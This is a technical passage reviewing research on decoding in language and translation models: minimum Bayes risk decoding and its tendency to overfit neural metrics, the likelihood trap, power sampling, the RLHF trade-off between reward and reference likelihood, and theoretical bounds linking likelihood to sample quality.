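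Eikema and Aziz also tested whether samples resemble human translations in other ways. On the held-out sentences, they compared samples, beam search outputs and human references by length and by how closely their words, adjacent word pairs and word order matched the training data. Samples were about as long as the references, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. On nearly all the word statistics, the references matched the training data best and beam search outputs worst, with samples in between and often close to the references.

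These comparisons show that beam search introduces some of the faults that researchers had blamed on the models, but they are weak evidence about translation quality. Shuffling the human references among the source sentences would not change their length and word statistics, but nearly every translation would be wrong.

### Samples are often worse than beam search

When Eikema and Aziz scored individual translations, samples did worse than beam search. They used METEOR, which measures overlap with a human reference on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives some credit for synonyms and related word forms. From English to German, beam search scored 34.9 on the test set and a single sample averaged 20.5, a gap of 14.4 points. The gap was 12.8 points from German to English and close to zero from English to Nepali or Sinhala, where beam search also scored poorly.

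One reason is that the probabilities of unlikely tokens add up. Every token in the vocabulary has some probability, and Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible ones have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A translation of 30 tokens then has a 60% chance of containing at least one, and everything after it continues from the mistake. Beam search avoids such tokens, and it also benefits from tuning, since developers choose the beam width and length penalty that work best.

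The average score of single samples estimates expected quality. That score can be good even if the mode is an empty translation, but a model can also match the length and vocabulary of human translations and still produce mediocre samples. Chat systems reduce this problem with temperature and cut-offs, which Eikema and Aziz left out to study the model's own distribution.

The samples included good translations. When Eikema and Aziz used the human reference to pick the best of several samples, they needed only 5 to 10 to beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, and 15 to 25 for English to German on the test set. In practice, the difficulty is finding the good sample without a reference.

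### Choosing the output most like the others

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* compares the samples with each other and returns the one that is most similar to the rest on average. It comes from statistical decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss, and speech recognition and translation researchers were using it by the early 2000s. It needs a utility function $u(h, y)$, which scores a candidate $h$ as if $y$ were the correct translation. It then selects

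$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y) \;\approx\; \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(h, y^{(s)}\big),$$

where $H$ is the set of candidates and $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are samples from the model. The samples stand in for the full distribution, and usually they also serve as the candidates.

Suppose a model translating the French "Il pleut" gives all its probability to three outputs, and the utility function rates the two good ones as 0.8 similar:

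| Candidate | Probability | Utility against "It is raining" | Utility against "It's raining" | Utility against empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.55** |
| "It's raining" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The empty translation is the mode, but MBR chooses "It is raining" because the two good translations resemble each other and nothing else resembles the empty one.

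Now suppose the utility function gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The 0.8s become zeros, and each candidate's expected utility is simply its own probability: 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The empty translation wins. The same holds in general, since

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[h = y] = p(h \mid x).$$

Searching for the mode is therefore a special case of MBR that gives credit only for an exact match. Eikema and Aziz make this point, as does Aboulalaâ. Exact matching is reasonable when a system has to pick one of a few labels, but a translation can be correct even if its wording differs from the reference.

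MBR works only if good outputs have more total probability than bad ones that resemble each other. If the empty translation had a probability of 0.6 in the example, MBR would choose it too. Good results from MBR are therefore some evidence that the distribution as a whole is sound.

Eikema and Aziz tried it with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility function. The table averages both directions of translation:

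| METEOR score | Beam search | One sample | MBR | Best of 30, chosen with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, test | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held-out | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, test | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR recovered most of the quality that single samples had lost. It still trailed beam search for German, and its advantage on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets came entirely from translating out of English. The comparison is also tilted towards MBR, because it chose translations using METEOR, the same metric used to score them.

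### Better metrics and how MBR exploits them

MBR became more attractive once researchers had neural metrics, networks trained to predict human ratings of a translation. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used the metric BLEURT as the utility function, with 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors in each output. Major errors counted 5 points and most minor ones counted 1.

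From English to German, beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence, and MBR with two versions of BLEURT averaged 1.57 and 1.66. The better translations were much less likely under the model, with average log-likelihoods of −18.7 and −24.4, against −11.5 for beam search. When MBR used BLEU, which rewards shared wording, its translations were about as likely as those from beam search and only slightly better. From German to English, MBR with BLEURT also had fewer errors than beam search, but the difference was not statistically significant.

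MBR made translations worse when the model was weaker. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German test with a model a quarter of the size and had translators rate the results from 0 to 6. MBR raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67 with the large model but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.55 with the small one. This fits the requirement that good outputs outweigh bad ones, since a weaker model produces both worse candidates and worse substitutes for the reference translation.

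MBR can also select translations that the metric overrates. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with Google's general language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, drawing 128 samples per sentence. Every reference-based metric they tried gave its highest score to the translations that MBR had selected with that same metric. But across six language pairs, human raters generally rated translations selected with a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding, and in a few cases significantly worse.

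In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding got the meaning right, but MBR with either of two leading metrics chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

Using a different metric for evaluation did not solve the problem, because neural metrics tend to share the same biases. Kovacs and colleagues had more success combining metrics during selection. They ranked the samples by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank, and raters found the results significantly better than those from greedy decoding. They suggest that MBR's earlier gains came largely from more fluent wording, which newer language models produce anyway, so the metric's errors now matter more. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

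### MBR in 2025 and 2026

MBR is still one of two widely used ways of selecting translations by estimated quality, according to Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) in *When is more search useful?*. The other scores each candidate separately. MBR's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since comparing every candidate with every other takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 samples. In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many others kept improving. For MBR, however, they measured this gain with the same metric that selected the translations, and they caution that it may not carry over to other metrics.

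Gaming the metric is also still a problem. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) found it with all five utility functions they tested and with two variants of MBR. When they selected English–German translations with COMET, a neural metric, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points while BLEU fell by 0.5. Several other metrics also rose, but by less, perhaps because the translations really were better or because the metrics share biases. To reduce gaming, they treat small irregularities in the table of pairwise scores as noise and remove them before choosing a translation. They report that this improves scores on a range of other metrics.

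*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the translation competition's automatic ranking might favour systems that use MBR or similar selection methods. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the system ranked first automatically for all but one language pair did considerably worse with human raters. Developers can also optimise for a metric during training, so this result is more a reason to distrust the metrics than to distrust MBR in particular.

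Some competitors have stopped relying on these metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model compare candidate translations in pairs and chose the one that won most often. They first tested this on translations by the previous year's systems, which people had already rated. Metrics that score one translation at a time ranked these little better than chance. From English to Russian, the best metric had a rank correlation of 0.09 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for the best language-model judge. Wu and colleagues did not test MBR, but if neural metrics can no longer tell strong translations apart, MBR has less to gain from using them.

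*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies MBR beyond translation, to language model responses in general. It points out that when MBR works directly on text, it can only return a response the model has already sampled. For tasks whose answers have a definite structure, the paper proposes computing the best answer from all the samples together, even if no sample matches that answer exactly.

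The extra computation MBR needs can also be moved from use to training. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) used MBR with models that mark the errors in a translation, then trained a model to reproduce MBR's choices. With greedy decoding, that model performed as well as MBR. A model trained this way can also learn the metric's biases, and the paper lists reducing them as an open problem.

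## How closely likelihood tracks quality within a prompt and across prompts

A sampler almost never returns the mode of a long output. Likelihood could still be a useful guide to the responses it does return, and developers rely on it when they keep the most likely of several samples or lower the temperature to favour likely text. Whether this works depends on what they are comparing:

1. Responses to different prompts. Does the model answer better on the prompts where its responses are more likely?
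2. Several responses to one prompt. Is the more likely response the better one?
3. Decoding settings. If a lower temperature or a wider beam raises the average likelihood of the output, does average quality rise with it?

Preference training compares responses to the same prompt, so a correlation across prompts says little about it. A model can show a clear correlation across prompts and none within any prompt. Suppose it answers an easy question and a hard question eight times each:

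| Question | Log-likelihood of the answer (nats) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −10 | 3 | 1 |
| Easy | −12 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | −30 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | −32 | 1 | 3 |

Over all 16 answers, the correlation between log-likelihood and correctness is 0.50. Within each question it is zero, because the more likely answers are right as often as the less likely ones. This pattern arises easily because hard questions often need longer answers, which have lower likelihoods.

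Likelihood would help someone decide which of the two questions to trust the model on, but it wouldn't help them choose between answers to the same question. A decoding method that returned only the more likely answers to each question would raise the average log-likelihood from −21 to −20 nats but leave accuracy at 50%.

### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

Ott and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 translations of each sentence from their English–French model and kept the one with the highest likelihood. As they drew more samples, the likelihood of the chosen translation kept rising, but its BLEU score rose at first and then fell. Shorter output explains little of the drop, because BLEU's multiplier for short output fell only from 0.975 at 300 samples to 0.966 at 10,000. Part of the drop comes from outputs that copy the source sentence.

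They also plotted likelihood against BLEU for the samples of four sentences. Translations with high BLEU scores had high likelihoods, but those with low scores could have almost any likelihood. Some of the likely, low-scoring outputs were copies. Others were good translations that BLEU scored too low, so part of the weak correlation comes from the metric. One group of these translations used the masculine "choix" where the reference had the feminine "élection", which changed the form of later words so they no longer matched the reference.

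Human ratings avoid that problem. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue the first 20 words of a text. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so length could not affect the comparison. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats, then fell as log-likelihood rose further.

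At that turning point, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 0.14. Among GPT-2's continuations, one with a log-likelihood of −229 nats was a string of random names, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call the decline in quality at the highest likelihoods the "likelihood trap".

They did not investigate what causes the trap, but training puts little pressure on a model to avoid it. A repetitive continuation at −14 nats has less than a millionth of the total probability, so removing it would free almost no probability for better text. It can remain far more likely than any single good continuation while barely raising the training loss.

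Developers cannot reuse the turning point as a threshold, because the 100 continuations came from many prompts and the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples had a log-likelihood above −58 nats, while for some others nearly half did.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the rising part of the curve. Their method, selective sampling, evaluates whole responses. It discards those with a likelihood above the turning point and favours the likelier ones among the rest. In a comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings, it did worse than temperature sampling, nucleus sampling and top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Using a fixed likelihood threshold was probably one cause.

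Two responses with the same likelihood can differ in quality. When raters compared pairs of equally likely continuations, they preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled from the model's unmodified distribution. Ott and colleagues found that beam search outputs had higher BLEU scores than samples of the same likelihood. A few very bad tokens can go unnoticed in the total likelihood: 30 tokens with probability 0.5 each are about as likely as 28 tokens at 0.9 and two at 1 in 7,500. A score for the whole response treats both cases alike, but lowering the temperature makes the two very unlikely tokens rare.

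### Likelihood and correctness on six benchmarks

Zenn and Geiping measured all these correlations on newer models. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and half were post-trained versions. The six benchmarks, with up to 500 prompts from each, were:

- MATH500, competition mathematics
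- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MMLU, here questions on algebra, anatomy and astronomy
- MedQA, medical exam questions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- IFEval, instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as formatting rules

They used eight decoding methods. Four change the next-token probabilities: low temperature, nucleus sampling, top-k sampling and ε-sampling, which removes tokens below a fixed probability. Two try to find the most likely response. These are beam search and best-of-N, which here draws N responses and returns the most likely one. The other two are forms of power sampling, which favours responses with a high likelihood over the whole sequence.

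Zenn and Geiping worked at four levels, because they separated changes of setting within one method from changes of method:

| Comparison | Did more likely responses tend to be more correct? |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, with the same model and method | Usually, most strongly on MATH500, but the reverse for base models on IFEval |
| Different settings of one method | No consistent pattern |
| Different methods | Often on MATH500, with mixed results elsewhere |
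| Different responses to one prompt | No on average, except on MATH500 |

To compare responses across prompts, Zenn and Geiping sorted a benchmark's responses into ten groups by likelihood, then correlated each group's average log-likelihood with its accuracy. On MATH500, the correlation for the base version of Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect. However, grouping makes correlations look stronger. In the example with two questions, treating the four rows as groups raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.995. They also calculated rank correlations on ungrouped responses, which showed the same pattern, though less extreme.

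How closely likelihood tracked correctness across prompts depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, and hardly at all on the decoding method. Likelihood also tended to track correctness more closely where models were more accurate.

On IFEval, the benchmark closest to everyday alignment, base models' more likely responses were correct less often, sometimes much less often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models had seen few examples of instruction-following, or that the most natural continuation of a prompt ignores its formatting rules. In post-trained models, the correlation between likelihood and correctness was positive but small. Post-training may therefore have brought likelihood closer to correctness, but this comparison was also across prompts, so it doesn't show that the better of two responses to the same prompt became the more likely one.

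When Zenn and Geiping changed a method's settings to favour more likely text, the outputs nearly always became more likely, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when they picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. Power sampling reliably found more likely responses, but they weren't always more correct.

The within-prompt comparison measured the rank correlation between likelihood and quality across 32 responses to each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Correlations were somewhat higher on prompts that a model usually got right, but they varied widely.

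Two further experiments fit this result. In majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen, weighting each vote by its likelihood often gave worse results than counting votes equally. Fine-tuning Qwen3 base models on their own high-likelihood responses tended to improve performance on MATH500 but gave mixed results elsewhere.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 already avoids most unlikely text, so the within-prompt test can't show whether likelihood separates sensible responses from garbled ones. Zenn and Geiping also capped responses at 3,072 tokens and mostly turned off the models' extended reasoning, since models that used it often reached the cap before answering. The results therefore provide little evidence about today's reasoning models. They also concern correctness, while preference data reflects tone and helpfulness as well.

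### Why favouring likely responses can still help

If likelihood barely predicts which response to a prompt is right, favouring likely responses should not help much. Yet Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used nothing but a model's own likelihoods to improve its reasoning substantially. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw responses from

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha},$$

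where $\alpha > 1$ shifts probability towards responses that are already likely. This amounts to applying a temperature of $1/\alpha$ to whole responses, not token by token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that can either guess the answer to 2+2 or plan and calculate first. The guess looks attractive at the first token, so a low temperature favours it, even though planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time.

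Sampling from $p_\alpha$ exactly is intractable, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when only the relative probabilities of outcomes are known:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm compares $p^\alpha$ for the new and old versions, and corrects for how easily the rewriting step produces each one. If the resulting ratio is at least 1, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the ratio.
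4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model writes the next block.

This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With $\alpha = 4$, Karan and Du report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, alongside the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

| Accuracy | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
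| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in 11 of the 12 cases, across three models tested on these benchmarks and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates on general requests.

An identity that Zenn and Geiping derive helps to reconcile the two sets of results. For any measure of quality $q$ and a given prompt,

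$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(q, \log p\big).$$

For a given prompt, a small increase in $\alpha$ raises expected quality exactly when the likelier responses sampled from $p_\alpha$ tend to be better. Gains from power sampling are therefore evidence that likelihood and quality are positively correlated within prompts, at least over part of the range of $\alpha$. But the correlation can change sign as $\alpha$ grows.

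Suppose a model can reach the right answer to a question by three different lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.12. One tempting mistake has probability 0.16. The remaining 0.48 is spread over 48 other errors that each lead to a different wrong answer. Sharpening then has this effect:

| $\alpha$ | Right answer | Tempting mistake | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 2 | 59% | 35% | 7% |
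| 4 | 49% | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 23% | 77% | under 0.1% |

Sharpening helps at first because it removes scattered errors, which are individually unlikely. Once they are gone, further sharpening raises the probability of a mistake that was already the most likely response before sharpening, more likely than any one correct line of reasoning.

Karan and Du's results are consistent with this. On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 25 points, and low temperature alone raised it by 19. Across models, accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 4$ and fairly stable from $\alpha = 2$ upwards, which implies that the average covariance was close to zero in that range. Zenn and Geiping sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which corresponds to applying $\alpha = 4$ token by token. They may have found little correlation within prompts because the low temperature had already removed most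 of the errors that can be identified by their low likelihood.

The two papers' results still differ on how much power sampling improves on low-temperature sampling outside mathematics. Karan and Du found gains on HumanEval and GPQA, where Zenn and Geiping's results were mixed. The two papers used different models and algorithms. Zenn and Geiping used the method from *Scalable Power Sampling* and another from *Power-SMC* (2026), which reports accuracy comparable to that of Karan and Du's algorithm at 7 to 40 times the speed. No experiment has yet tested whether the models or the algorithms explain the difference.

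Sharpening can also make individual responses better but a vote among them worse. In the example, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 4 increases the chance that a single response is right from 36% to 49%, but it also changes the most common answer from the right one to the tempting mistake. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found this pattern in practice. With $\alpha = 4$, voting became less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

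They also point out that the same exponent changes the odds between responses far more on some prompts than on others. Moving from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 4$ multiplies the odds favoring the likelier of two responses by $e^{3g}$, where $g$ is the gap between their log-likelihoods. That factor is about 20 for a gap of 1 nat and about ten trillion for a gap of 10 nats. Yang and colleagues replace the raw likelihood with a response's rank among responses to the same prompt, and limit the extra weight given to those near the top. In their tests, this reversed the losses.

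Other methods that use likelihood to measure quality also need tuning. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes a way to choose sets of responses that are both good and different from each other. Its quality score is the likelihood raised to a power, and the paper reports that a power of 1, which leaves the likelihood unchanged, was rarely the best choice.

### Reward and reference likelihood in aligned models

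Most of the likelihoods discussed so far came from the model that wrote the response. Ott and colleagues used their translation model's own probabilities, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2's, and Zenn and Geiping used those of each model they tested. Karan and Du instead used the base model to score the reinforcement-trained model's answers to MATH500, and found that these answers clustered at the highest length-normalised likelihoods. Training for correct answers had moved the model towards text that was already likely under the base model.

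Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, also scored an aligned model's responses with the reference model. They argue that, over large batches of responses, reward and reference likelihood pull in opposite directions. Their derivation starts from the best solution to the RLHF objective, with its normalising constant $Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

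$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} = \log \pi(y) + \log Z.$$

Now average both sides over $N$ responses sampled from the aligned model $\pi$. For large $N$, the average of $\log \pi(y)$ settles near a fixed value, the negative of the model's entropy $H(\pi)$. This is the reasoning behind the typical set of coin tosses, with a whole response in place of each toss. The chance that the average misses this value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log \pi(y)$. So, with high probability,

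$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i) \approx \log Z - H(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is constant, so if one batch has a higher average reward than another, its average reference log-likelihood must be lower by $1/\beta$ nats for each unit of reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a batch whose average reward is 0.2 higher has an average reference log-likelihood 2 nats lower.

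The formula does not apply to single responses, because $\log \pi(y)$ can vary a lot from one to the next. Individual responses can even show the opposite trend. Tan and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained with RLHF to be helpful. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 decoding settings, combining five ways of removing unlikely tokens with five temperatures. Reward and reference likelihood had a rank correlation of +0.38 across individual responses, but −0.93 across large batches formed by resampling the responses from each setting. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox.

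The batch result depends on the differences between decoding settings. If every batch were drawn independently from one distribution, the batch averages would have the same correlation as the individual responses, which was positive. The correlation reversed because higher temperatures produced batches with higher reward and lower reference likelihood. The formula doesn't guarantee this outcome, since it applies to samples from the aligned model itself, and changing the temperature also changes the average of $\log \pi(y)$. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of decoding settings than about which of two responses is better. The +0.38 correlation can't show which of two responses to the same prompt is better either, because it pools responses to 1,000 prompts.

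Tan and colleagues found an even stronger correlation between batches, −0.97, for a model trained with DPO. Here they calculated the reward from the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the reference model's, so a response with a low reference probability tends to get a high reward by construction. This makes the result less informative.

The trade-off between batches is compatible with Karan and Du's finding that training raised the base model's likelihood of the answers. Lowering $\beta$ gives reward more influence, and the covariance identity has a counterpart for this change:

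$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(r, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Stronger training moves the model towards text that is likely under the reference model if higher-reward responses tend to have higher reference likelihood, and away from such text if they tend to have lower reference likelihood. A low reference likelihood is therefore not by itself a sign that alignment has made a response worse.

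The solution to the RLHF objective also shows how the aligned model's likelihood relates to quality within a prompt. The difference between two responses' log-likelihoods is their difference under the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gains 10 nats relative to the other. If the better response was 15 nats less likely under the reference model, it is still 5 nats less likely under the aligned model, even after perfect training.

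## What raising the likelihood of a good response guarantees

The findings from translation suggest an argument against likelihood-based alignment:

1. A translation model's most probable output is often bad, and among its outputs for one prompt the likelier ones are not reliably better.
2. Aligned language models also spread probability over whole responses, so the same holds for them.
3. Alignment training raises the probability of responses that people judged good.
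4. Alignment training therefore has the wrong target.

The evidence that a model's most likely output can be bad is strong for long outputs and weaker for aligned models, although exact search found that the most likely output was empty for 16% of the prompts given to Alpaca. "Raising the probability of good responses" is an exact description of supervised fine-tuning but only a loose one of DPO, whose loss depends on the margin between preferred and rejected responses. Even if every premise is true, it doesn't follow that raising this probability is the wrong target. The claim that likely outputs may be bad is about outputs selected for their high probability, whereas training selects responses for their quality and then changes their probability.

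Raising the likelihood of good responses can make a model's samples much better without changing its most likely output, the mode. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 good translations, and a model gives each one a probability of 0.00005, for a total of 50%. The mode is the empty translation, with a probability of 0.0001. If training raises each good translation to 0.00009, 90% of samples are good. The mode is still empty, so judging the training by the mode alone would miss this large improvement.

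The translation findings are an objection only if a model can make good responses more likely without producing better ones. This is true, and it has little to do with modes.

### A long response is almost never sampled

A good 200-token response with an average log-likelihood of −0.5 nats per token has a total log-likelihood of −100 nats, or a probability of about 4 in $10^{44}$. If training raises the total by 20 nats, the response becomes almost 500 million times as likely, at about 2 in $10^{35}$. A service that answered the prompt a billion times a second would still need more than $10^{18}$ years, on average, to produce that exact response once.

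A model almost never produces any particular long response, so that response adds nothing measurable to expected quality, before or after training. Training on it matters only through its effect on other responses, which share the same network. That effect is usually good, or supervised fine-tuning would not work, but the likelihood of the training response does not measure it. Short answers such as "Paris." are different, because raising their likelihood directly changes what users see.

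The same 20-nat increase could be spread evenly across the response, raising the typical token's probability from 0.61 to 0.67, or it could come from a single token whose probability rises from one in a billion to about one half. If that token is the opening word, about half of the model's responses to the prompt now begin with it, and whether they are better depends on what the model writes next.

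### A model that produces noise 99% of the time

How bad can the other responses get while the good ones stay likely? Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, answered this for models that generate images, using an argument that van den Oord had published with Dambre. Take a good model $p$ and a model $n$ that produces only noise, and build a third that uses the good one 1% of the time:

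$$m(y) = 0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,n(y).$$

Since $n(y)$ cannot be negative, $m(y)$ is at least $0.01\,p(y)$, and so

$$\log m(y) \ge \log p(y) - \ln 100 \approx \log p(y) - 4.6.$$

A mixture that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99% gives every output a log-likelihood at most 4.6 nats below the good model's. That loss is negligible for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A 200-token response with a log-likelihood of −100 nats would fall to −104.6 at worst, or from −0.500 to −0.523 per token.

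Other gains in likelihood can easily hide the small loss from mixing in noise. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time, but in a different style from the demonstrations. Training teaches it that style, which raises the log-likelihood of each demonstration by 20 nats, but also makes it output noise 99% of the time, which lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats. Each demonstration's log-likelihood is then at least 15.4 nats higher than before training, while expected quality has dropped from 0.9 to about 0.01.

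The noise hurts the model's predictions only at the start of a response. Suppose the noise is random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. After the first token of a good response, the odds are nearly 200 to 1 that the text came from the good model, so the mixture predicts the remaining tokens almost exactly as the good model would. It loses nearly all of the 4.6 nats on the first token. To score an existing response, a researcher feeds the model good text at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own noise. Theis and colleagues note a useful consequence, which is that a mixture with terrible samples can still be excellent at filling in the missing part of a real image.

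Likelihood can also be very low when samples are good. A model that has memorised one perfect answer to each prompt has an expected quality of 1, but it gives every other good answer a probability of zero. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent for high-dimensional data, and that researchers should evaluate a model directly on its intended task.

### The best case for likelihood

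The mixture argument does not make likelihood worthless. If a model's likelihoods are close enough to ideal, its samples have to be good. Let $P$ be an ideal distribution of responses, one that a developer would be happy to sample from, and let the training responses be random draws from it. On fresh draws from $P$, a model $Q$ has an average log-likelihood of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log Q(y)] = -H(P) - D(P \,\|\, Q).$$

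The entropy $H(P)$ does not depend on the model, so each nat of improvement is a nat less divergence from the ideal. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much worse the model can be. For quality between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[q] - \mathbb{E}_Q[q]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, D(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the model's expected quality is within 0.1 of the ideal, and at 0.5 nats it is within 0.5. From 2 nats upwards the bound is 1 or more, which is uninformative because quality cannot differ by more than 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for divergences that large, but at 2 nats it still allows a loss of 0.93.

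These figures are in nats per response. For a 200-token response, 2 nats is 0.01 nats per token, and the 0.02 nats needed for a useful guarantee is 0.0001 nats per token.

A better bound exists if every response is simply good or bad and the ideal distribution contains only good ones. In that case the model's expected quality is at least $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence. The reason is that sorting responses into two piles, good and bad, can only reduce the divergence between two distributions, and the divergence between the piles is $-\ln$ of the model's probability of a good response. A mixture of the ideal distribution with useless noise hits this bound exactly:

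| Share of noise | Divergence from the ideal (nats) | Loss of expected quality | Largest loss Pinsker's inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 | no limit |

So the mixture is the worst case, and no model with the same divergence from an always-good distribution can have a lower expected quality.

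The divergence can't be calculated from a likelihood score alone because, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*, it also depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. An average log-likelihood of −100 nats could come from a perfect model if the data has 100 nats of entropy, or from a model that almost never gives a good response if the data has 90. The divergence also tends to grow with length. They construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter and show that, for any method of picking a model from the family, there can be at least a 25% chance that the divergence is $H/4n$ or more, where $H$ is now the number of tokens and $n$ the number of training examples. With 200 tokens, keeping that figure down to 0.02 takes 2,500 examples for one parameter.

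Other proofs avoid this problem by not going through the divergence. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a model trained by maximum likelihood to imitate an expert need not get worse as sequences get longer, provided that the expert's behaviour is among those the model can represent and that the total reward has a fixed range. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give explicit constants. If the demonstrator always answers as well as possible, then with probability $1-\delta$ the loss of expected quality is at most

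$$\frac{6 \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce and $m$ is the number of demonstrations. If the demonstrator sometimes answers badly, the limit is the square root of this. A network with 7 billion parameters of 32 bits each has so many possible settings that the formula asks for about nine trillion demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.1. Real models learn from vastly fewer, so the formula is far too pessimistic as a prediction. As a guarantee, it does not cover them.

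Preference data is further from the best case. A preferred response is only the better of two, and both may be poor. Even when the preferred responses are good, developers rarely have reason to think they appear in the data as often as they would in an ideal distribution.

### One good response and all good responses

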